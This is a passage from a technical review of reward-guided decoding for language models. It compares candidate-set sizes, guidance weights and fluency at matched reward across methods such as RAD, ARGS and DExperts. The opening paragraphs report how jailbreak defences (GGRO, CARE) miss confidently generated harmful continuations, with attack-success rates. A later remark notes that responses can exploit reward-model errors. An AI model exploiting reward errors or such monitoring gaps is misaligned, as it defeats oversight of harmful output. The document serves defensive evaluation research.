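This makes random and regular mixing a poor choice for goals that depend on a few decisions. Suppose a text has three decisive positions, and missing any one ruins the result. Guiding each step with probability λ = 0.1 would cover all three in one text out of a thousand. Even a signal that detects each position 80% of the time would detect all three in only about half the texts. Random mixing is better suited to goals such as a slightly warmer tone, where each guided word contributes a little.

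Uncertainty signals miss decisions that the base model makes confidently. In one of the two trained Qwen models, some of the largest changes were at positions where the original model had low entropy. When Akgül and colleagues used entropy alone to choose where to insert the trained model's tokens, the result matched the trained model for one of four model pairs and came close for another. For the other two, it did better than the original model but worse than the trained one.

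*Precision on Demand* (2026) describes a similar limit for a system that switches to more precise arithmetic when entropy is high. Text generated at low precision first diverged from the high-precision text after a median of two tokens, and the switch could prevent divergence only at uncertain steps.

Jailbreaks make this weakness more serious, because a model that has begun to comply may continue confidently. On a set of 100 prompts, raising GGRO's entropy threshold from 1.5 to 2.0 reduced the share of inserted tokens from 9.7% to 6.3% but increased successful attacks from 26% to 38%.

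The measure of uncertainty also affects which steps are guided. If three words are equally likely, the top probability is 0.33, low enough to trigger nudging, but the entropy is only 1.1 nats, too low to trigger GGRO. If one word has 70% and a thousand others share the rest equally, the entropy is 2.7 nats, so GGRO would intervene and nudging would not. When Lin and Zhang replaced entropy with the top probability, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 26% to 32%.

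Entropy can also be high where the choice of token has no effect on the reasoning. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) points out that this can happen when a model is choosing between near-synonyms. The paper proposes testing candidate positions by substituting a token and generating the rest of the text, which is more reliable but would be slow during decoding.

A signal based on disagreement can detect confident mistakes, but only if its threshold is low enough for the signal to reach. Shen and colleagues tried a moving average of the disagreement instead of their running total. With a threshold of 1.0, 96% of attacks of one type succeeded against Vicuna, the same as with no defence, probably because an average of numbers no greater than 1 almost never reaches 1. With a threshold of 0.5, none of these attacks succeeded.

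Even when the signal works, the text can go wrong again after guidance stops. Hu and colleagues tested a version of CARE that keeps guiding for the rest of the response after the first detection. At full contrastive strength, this version reduced harmful responses from 4.57% to 3.54%, but quality fell from 49.63 to 45.41. At most of the lower strengths, it was less safe than the version that kept checking.

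How far the program rolls back also matters. With a 20-token buffer, further rewriting attempts stopped helping once harmful responses had fallen to about 4.5%. A 60-token buffer reduced them to about 1% with a single attempt. A longer rollback probably helps because it is more likely to remove the words that led to the harmful answer. As the buffer grew, quality declined gradually and users waited longer for the text to appear.

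## How coherent is the text at the same reward?

Raising the guidance weight usually brings more of the wanted attribute but less fluent text, so comparing two methods at arbitrary weights can be misleading. Deng and Raffel used RAD to steer GPT-2 Large from negative openings towards positive continuations, with either 20 or 50 candidate tokens per step. At a weight of 30, the larger set produced more positive texts (52.3% against 43.9%) but had higher perplexity (25.0 against 16.7). The smaller set needed a weight of 60 to reach a similar share of positive texts, 53.2%, and its perplexity was then almost the same, 25.1.

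It is fairer to compare two methods at matched reward, meaning at settings where both achieve the same attribute score. Few papers do this, but their tables often include enough settings for readers to make the comparison themselves. The published tests of RAD, FUDGE and ARGS vary the size of the candidate set but never remove it, so they can show whether a narrow set is better than a wider one, but not how the text would read if the candidates were unrestricted.

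### Detoxification with 20 or 50 candidates

To test detoxification, Deng and Raffel gave GPT-2 Large 10,000 harmless openings and sampled 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each. They scored the continuations with Perspective API, a Google service that rates toxicity from 0 to 1. The toxicity figures below are the highest of the 25 scores for each opening, averaged over all openings. They measured perplexity with GPT-2 XL, a larger model.

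| Weight | Toxicity, k = 20 | Toxicity, k = 50 | Perplexity, k = 20 | Perplexity, k = 50 | Ratio of perplexities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.265 | 0.267 | 12.54 | 16.86 | 1.34 |
| 50 | 0.183 | 0.183 | 13.06 | 17.62 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 0.148 | 0.146 | 13.70 | 18.97 | 1.38 |
| 200 | 0.114 | 0.112 | 15.93 | 23.63 | 1.48 |
| 300 | 0.099 | 0.099 | 19.97 | 32.84 | 1.64 |

Both candidate sets reach almost the same toxicity at each weight, so each row compares them at nearly the same reward. The smaller set always has lower perplexity, but most of the difference has little to do with guidance. Perplexity is already 34% higher with 50 candidates at the mildest weight, because sampling from 50 tokens gives less predictable text than sampling from 20. The ratio between the two perplexities hardly changes up to a weight of 100. It then climbs to 1.64, and only this later rise suggests that using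 fewer candidates limits the damage from guidance.

Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024) reran RAD with 20 and 40 candidate tokens in *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*. They also reported MAUVE, which here measures how closely the guided texts resemble the base model's unguided ones. At a toxicity of about 0.18, MAUVE was 0.95 for both sets, although perplexity was 12.1 with 20 candidates and 15.3 with 40. At a toxicity of about 0.10, MAUVE was 0.69 with 20 candidates and 0.60 with 40. The smaller set therefore mainly makes the text more predictable under mild guidance, and under strong guidance it also keeps the text closer to what the base model would have written.

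Strong guidance reduced fluency even with a larger base model. Deng and Raffel used the same small reward model to steer LLaMA models with 20 candidate tokens. With the 7-billion-parameter model, toxicity fell from 0.338 to 0.125 at a weight of 500, while perplexity rose from 12.9 to 30.0. With the 65-billion-parameter model, toxicity fell from 0.337 to 0.133, while perplexity rose from 10.4 to 28.6. Distinct-2 also dropped from about 0.8 to 0.7 for both, so the text became more repetitive as well as less predictable.

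LLaMA 7B needed a weight of 200 to reach the same toxicity as GPT-2 at 50. Deng and Raffel suggest this is because LLaMA splits text into tokens differently from the reward model, which distorts the scores. Troshin and colleagues later guided Llama 2 7B with a reward model that used the same tokens, and toxicity fell to 0.162 at a weight of 50. Their reward model was also much larger, so the shared tokens may not fully explain the drop.

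### When a narrow set limits control

Detoxification is easy with a narrow candidate set because most of the likely words are harmless. Changing sentiment is harder. Liu and colleagues, who assembled the test's openings, called an opening negative only if all 25 of GPT-2's unguided continuations were negative. The next table gives Deng and Raffel's perplexities at matched sentiment, interpolated between the neighbouring weights they tested.

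| Task | Share of positive texts | Perplexity, k = 20 | Perplexity, k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative openings, steered positive | 40% | 15.8 | 20.8 |
| Negative openings, steered positive | 50% | 20.7 | 24.2 |
| Negative openings, steered positive | 53% | 24.7 | 25.5 |
| Negative openings, steered positive | 60% | not reached | 31.8 |
| Positive openings, steered negative | 50% | 17.8 | 21.7 |
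| Positive openings, steered negative | 45% | 24.6 | 22.6 |
| Positive openings, steered negative | 35% | not reached | 27.8 |

With 20 candidates, the text is more predictable at modest targets, but this advantage disappears as the target gets harder. When steering negative openings, the two sets have about the same perplexity at 53%, and the larger set's text is more varied, with a distinct-2 of 0.81 against 0.73. The larger set can also reach 63.6%, at a perplexity of 39.2. When steering positive openings, the larger set already has a lower perplexity at about 45%, at 22.5 against 25.5.

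Raising the guidance weight eventually helps less with 20 candidates than with 50, because the smaller set contains fewer suitable words. As the weight grows, the program increasingly picks whichever candidate the guide scores highest, so further increases have little effect. With 20 candidates, raising the weight from 50 to 60 added only 2.0 percentage points of positive texts and increased perplexity by 3.3. With 50 candidates, raising it from 20 to 30 added 10.7 points and increased perplexity by 4.0.

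Neutral openings did not have this problem. With 20 candidates, 96.6% of the continuations were positive at a perplexity of 25.1, while the larger set reached 96.7% at 34.0. (Deng and Raffel report one perplexity per setting for neutral and opposing openings alike, so the true figures for each kind may differ somewhat.)

Troshin and colleagues found the same limit when they repeated the test. With 20 candidates, the original RAD reached at most 53.0% positive texts from negative openings, with a perplexity of 28.4 and a MAUVE of 0.76. With 40 candidates, one setting was better on all three measures, with 55.8% positive texts, a perplexity of 27.7 and a MAUVE of 0.80.

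A developer could therefore start with a small set of candidate tokens and enlarge it only if the reward levels off below the target. Increasing the guidance weight at that point mostly damages the text.

### The quality of the guide

A better guide can improve the trade-off more than a different candidate set. Troshin and colleagues built RAD-Q, a version of RAD that scores every possible next token in one run. One RAD-Q model, trained to reproduce the original guide's scores, controlled sentiment better than the original. With 40 candidates and negative openings, it produced 61.4% positive texts at a perplexity of 28.2, compared with 60.7% at 41.6 for the original.

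They suggest that the copy may have been easier to train. In the original data, the same opening words can appear in both positive and negative reviews, so a guide trained on that data has to learn an average from conflicting examples. The copy learns from the original guide, which has already done this averaging and supplies a single target for each text.

To guard against unreliable scores, they also picked a random token from the vocabulary at each position during training and penalised the guide if its score for that token was far from its score for the text so far. The guide learns not to change the relative probabilities of most unfamiliar tokens. Removing this penalty made perplexity slightly worse at about the same toxicity. The penalty reduces errors in the guide itself, while the base model's candidate set excludes unlikely tokens, so the two can be used together.

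Comparing guides at only one toxicity level can miss large differences in perplexity. Troshin and colleagues trained another version of RAD-Q directly on the human toxicity ratings. At a toxicity of about 0.185, with 20 candidates, its perplexity was 12.3, almost the same as the original's 12.1. At a toxicity of about 0.10, its perplexity was 45.8, compared with 19.1 for the original.

Fluency measures can also rank two versions differently at the same target. At a toxicity of about 0.10, the version trained to copy the original had higher perplexity (24.5 against 19.1) but a better MAUVE score (0.75 against 0.69). Its texts were less predictable to GPT-2 XL but closer overall to the base model's usual output. Without human ratings, we can't tell which version's texts read better.

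### Candidate sets in FUDGE and ARGS

In the FUDGE comparison described earlier, Yang and Klein tested 100, 200 and 400 candidates at only one weight each, so we can't compare perplexity at equal success.

Their poetry experiment has the same limitation. FUDGE completed 44% of couplets correctly at a perplexity of 70.9, compared with 21% at 55.8 for a fine-tuned model and none at 44.3 for unguided GPT-2 Medium. Yang and Klein could have weakened FUDGE until it matched the fine-tuned model's 21%, but they left the weight at 1 to follow Bayes' rule. A separate grammar model scored both FUDGE and the fine-tuned model at 0.44, so by that measure FUDGE completed about twice as many couplets correctly without being less grammatical.

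The poetry results also show that automatic measures can be very inaccurate for unusual writing. Shakespeare's own second lines had a perplexity of 333.8 and a grammar score of 0.29, both worse than any of the machine-written lines. Yang and Klein point out that their measures are better suited to more modern English.

For ARGS, Khanov and colleagues found little difference between 10 and 40 candidates. Coherence stayed close to the unguided level at weights of 0.5 and 1 but dropped at large ones, and even the reward fell when the weight was too high. Set size probably had little effect because ARGS used greedy decoding. The 30 extra candidates all have lower logits than the first ten, so one of them is chosen only if its guide score is much higher. RAD samples from its candidates, so it can draw the extra ones by chance even when their guide scores are no higher.

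Two measures in the ARGS study, reward and coherence, are weak evidence of quality. The reward comes from the same reward model that guided the text, so any response that exploited the model's errors would score well. Coherence is the similarity between the response and the prompt, so an ungrammatical or repetitive answer can score well if it stays on topic. In one of the study's examples, unguided greedy decoding stayed on topic but kept asking a user how many strings of Christmas lights they wanted to connect.

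GPT-4's judgements are more independent. ARGS responses had an average reward of 6.87, about 1.12 points above greedy decoding. Khanov and colleagues describe this as a 19.56% improvement, but the percentage means little because adding a constant to every reward would change it without affecting any decision. If the gap were the same for every prompt, the reward model would predict that people prefer the ARGS response about 75% of the time. GPT-4 rated the ARGS response at least as good in 64% of 300 comparisons.

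GPT-4 rated the ARGS response as good as or better than the one from ordinary top-k sampling in 54% of comparisons, and preferred the sampled response in the other 46%. ARGS therefore won more often than it lost only if fewer than 9% of the comparisons were ties. Much of its advantage over greedy decoding may have come from avoiding repetition, which sampling also does.

One ARGS table happens to compare two methods at nearly equal reward. With OPT-1.3B as the base model, ARGS had an average reward of 5.98, and PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that retrains the model, had 5.88. ARGS scored better on diversity (0.322 against 0.247) and on similarity to the prompt (0.390 against 0.264). This is modest evidence that guided decoding can preserve variety at least as well as retraining, though both methods used the reward model that scored them.

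### How much of RAD's lead comes from the sampler?

Deng and Raffel conclude that RAD outperforms earlier guided decoding methods. In their table, at a toxicity of about 0.20, RAD with 20 candidates has a perplexity of about 12.8, compared with 32.4 for DExperts. But they ran only RAD and took the perplexities of PPLM, GeDi and DExperts from earlier papers. Those methods used nucleus sampling with p = 0.9, which at many steps allows more candidate tokens than RAD does.

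The unguided baseline in the table is also confusing, because Liu and colleagues originally reported a perplexity of 25.45 for unguided GPT-2 Large, while Deng and Raffel give 11.31. The lower figure appeared earlier in *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022), which describes a way to retrain a model on its own outputs, sorted by reward. Lu and colleagues credit the baseline to Liu and colleagues and say they used nucleus sampling with p = 0.9, as Liu and colleagues did.

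Lu and colleagues' toxicity and diversity figures for unguided GPT-2 match the original ones to the last decimal place. New samples would almost certainly have given slightly different numbers, so the texts were probably the same and only the perplexity calculation changed. Lu and colleagues don't explain the difference. They also kept the original perplexities for PPLM, GeDi and DExperts, which makes all three methods seem to have damaged the text far more than they did. In the original table, DExperts raised perplexity from 25.45 to 32.41, but in the later tables it appears to have nearly tripled perplexity.

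The baseline perplexity of 25.45 fits RAD's results better than 11.31 does. With 50 candidates and very mild guidance, RAD's perplexity was 16.86. A nucleus at p = 0.9 can contain hundreds of tokens when many words are plausible, so text sampled from it should have a higher perplexity than RAD's.

If 25.45 is the right baseline, the sampler explains most of RAD's lead. DExperts' perplexity is 2.53 times RAD's at the same toxicity. Switching from the nucleus to 20 candidates, with almost no guidance in either case, accounts for a factor of about 2.03:

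25.45 / 12.54 ≈ 2.03

The remaining factor is about 1.25. On a logarithmic scale, the sampler accounts for roughly three-quarters of the lead with 20 candidates and two-thirds with 50. These estimates assume that both papers calculated perplexity the same way and that guidance raises it by the same proportion with either sampler.

To test the remaining difference directly, Troshin and colleagues reran DExperts and RAD-Q on 1,000 openings, restricting both to the 20 most likely tokens and varying the guidance weight of each. RAD-Q still had lower perplexity at the same toxicity. They attribute this to its training, since RAD-Q learns to predict toxicity ratings while DExperts relies on two models trained to imitate toxic and non-toxic comments. RAD-Q, the newer method, therefore seems better, but by much less than the published table suggests.

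People may notice less difference in fluency than perplexity suggests. Liu and colleagues' raters found DExperts as fluent as unguided GPT-2, despite its higher perplexity. When Lu and colleagues asked people to compare Quark with DExperts, 26% of the ratings favoured Quark for fluency and 21% favoured DExperts, although the reported perplexity was 12.5 for Quark and 32.4 for DExperts.

### Other errors in the copied results

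Another mistake in the tables makes DExperts look more fluent than it was. Liu and colleagues reported a perplexity of 45.83 for steering text towards positive sentiment, but both later papers give 25.83. This is probably a typing error, since smaller versions of DExperts had perplexities of 42 and 43 on the same task. With the correct figure, RAD's apparent lead on sentiment is larger, though the difference in samplers inflates that lead too.

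The toxicity scores are not all comparable either, because Google updates the Perspective API that produces them. When Deng and Raffel rescored the baselines in 2023, unguided GPT-2 dropped from its 2021 score of 0.527 to 0.384, and DExperts dropped from 0.314 to 0.201. Deng and Raffel kept the published score of 0.196 for Quark, which had been trained with an older version of the API. DExperts and Quark therefore look almost equal in the newer table, though Quark was far ahead when Lu and colleagues compared them.

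Two methods can be compared without matching their rewards when one does better on both reward and fluency. Liu and colleagues tested DExperts without its expert, using the base model in its place and keeping the same sampler and scorer. Toxicity rose from 0.314 to 0.352 and perplexity from 32.4 to 52.0, so the full version was clearly better at these settings. When steering negative openings towards positive sentiment, the positive expert alone succeeded more often than the full method (43.8% against 36.4%) but had a higher perplexity (64.3 against 45.8), so choosing between them would require results at other weights.

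### Attribute collapse

Fluency can fall very quickly once guidance passes a certain strength. Zhong and colleagues named this attribute collapse, and their example, "The painting good", shows how attribute words can displace ordinary ones. To reduce it, they rebalance the guides' probabilities before combining them with the base model's, so that attribute words outweigh ordinary ones by less.

Troshin and colleagues' results show a similar pattern, even with a restricted candidate set. The table gives results for the version of RAD-Q trained directly on human ratings, with 40 candidates.

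| Weight | Toxicity | Perplexity | MAUVE | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.185 | 15.7 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.142 | 18.8 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| 200 | 0.111 | 39.5 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| 300 | 0.103 | 83.4 | 0.54 | 0.74 |

Between weights of 200 and 300, perplexity more than doubles while toxicity barely changes. The program seems to be choosing increasingly unlikely words from among the 40 candidates. Distinct-2 falls only moderately, so the output has not collapsed into a few repeated words, as it did with simple weighted decoding.

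With 20 candidates, the same guide had a perplexity of 45.8 at a weight of 300 and almost the same toxicity, 0.102. Halving the candidate set nearly halved the perplexity, but the text still became less coherent. The version of RAD-Q trained to copy the original guide had a lower perplexity, 32.3, at the same weight with 40 candidates. The weight at which text becomes incoherent therefore depends on the guide as well as the candidate set, and a weight that works in one system may be too high for another.

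Developers can look for the point where extra guidance stops being worthwhile. In the rerun of the original RAD with 20 candidates, increasing the weight from 10 to 100 lowered toxicity by 0.116 and raised perplexity by 0.9. Going from 200 to 300 lowered toxicity by only 0.016 and raised perplexity by 4.1, which is about 33 times as much added perplexity per unit of toxicity reduction. Liu and colleagues used a similar method to choose their sentiment weight of 3.2, the point where further gains in sentiment started to reduce fluency more.

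### Independent judges and current models

Results from GPT-2 and the first LLaMA models may not apply to models already trained to follow instructions. The GGRO experiments by Lin and Zhang, described earlier, are among the more useful recent tests because a separate model judged the answers. On the same set of assistant prompts that Khanov and colleagues used, ARGS did not obviously damage Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's answers, but it raised their helpfulness by only 0.09 points out of 10.

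Methods that use the reward model only to select among the base model's complete answers did much better. Choosing the best of 64 answers raised the score by 0.64 points, and rejection sampling, which accepts or rejects answers based on their reward, raised it by 0.54. Both used the same reward model as ARGS, so that model could evidently identify better answers. It was less successful at steering generation towards them one token at a time, perhaps because a finished answer is easier to judge than a fragment.

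On science questions, by contrast, ARGS was almost as accurate as the best of 64. The reward model's token-by-token scores were clearly useful there, so the small gain in helpfulness doesn't mean ARGS had no effect on current models.

These scores still don't show text quality at equal reward. Lin and Zhang tested ARGS at one setting and did not report its average reward. Their helpfulness score also combines content with fluency, so better advice could offset clumsy sentences. Lorandi and Belz ran GeDi only with its default settings, so their comparison doesn't show how fluent it would have been with weaker guidance.

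### A fair test

A fair test of a candidate set would use the same base model and guide throughout and vary only the set and the guidance weight. It should compare no restriction, top-k, a nucleus and a relative threshold, each with the weight at zero and at several higher values. The runs at zero weight would show how much each set changes the text without guidance, and would have exposed the sampler problem in RAD's comparison. The runs with no restriction would show whether a candidate set is necessary.

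The attribute score should come from a fixed evaluator that was not used to guide or train the system. The sentiment tests don't meet this standard. Deng and Raffel's guide and evaluator were both trained on SST-2, a set of film reviews, and Quark was trained using the evaluator itself. A guide and an evaluator trained on the same reviews may make the same mistakes, which would make strong guidance look more successful than it is.

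Before the test, the experimenters should choose at least two target scores, one easy to reach and one hard. For each candidate set, they should adjust the guidance weight until the text reaches the target, then compare fluency. If a set can't reach a target, they should report that, since it shows where the restriction has begun to limit control. The prompts should include some that the base model resists, because a wider set showed an advantage only on those.

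Readers who don't know which method produced which text should judge fluency separately from the attribute. Automatic measures can supplement their judgments, but average perplexity isn't enough. Liu and colleagues found that PPLM's average of 142 on positive sentiment came from occasional texts with extremely high perplexity. A developer could use the median and the share of very bad texts to tell whether a method makes every answer slightly worse or ruins a few. Developers also need to measure repetition, for the reasons given earlier.

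The texts should be several hundred tokens long. The 20-token continuations in the RAD and DExperts tests leave little room for a repetition loop to develop or for one odd word to affect later paragraphs.

The test also needs enough comparisons to detect a realistic difference. If readers prefer one method 55% of the time when they have a preference, detecting this with 80% power at the 5% significance level takes nearly 800 independent comparisons, not counting ties. Khanov and colleagues used 300 prompts for each comparison, and Liu and colleagues used 240 pairs of texts for each pair of detoxification methods. Samples of that size can detect a collapse in fluency but can easily miss a small loss.
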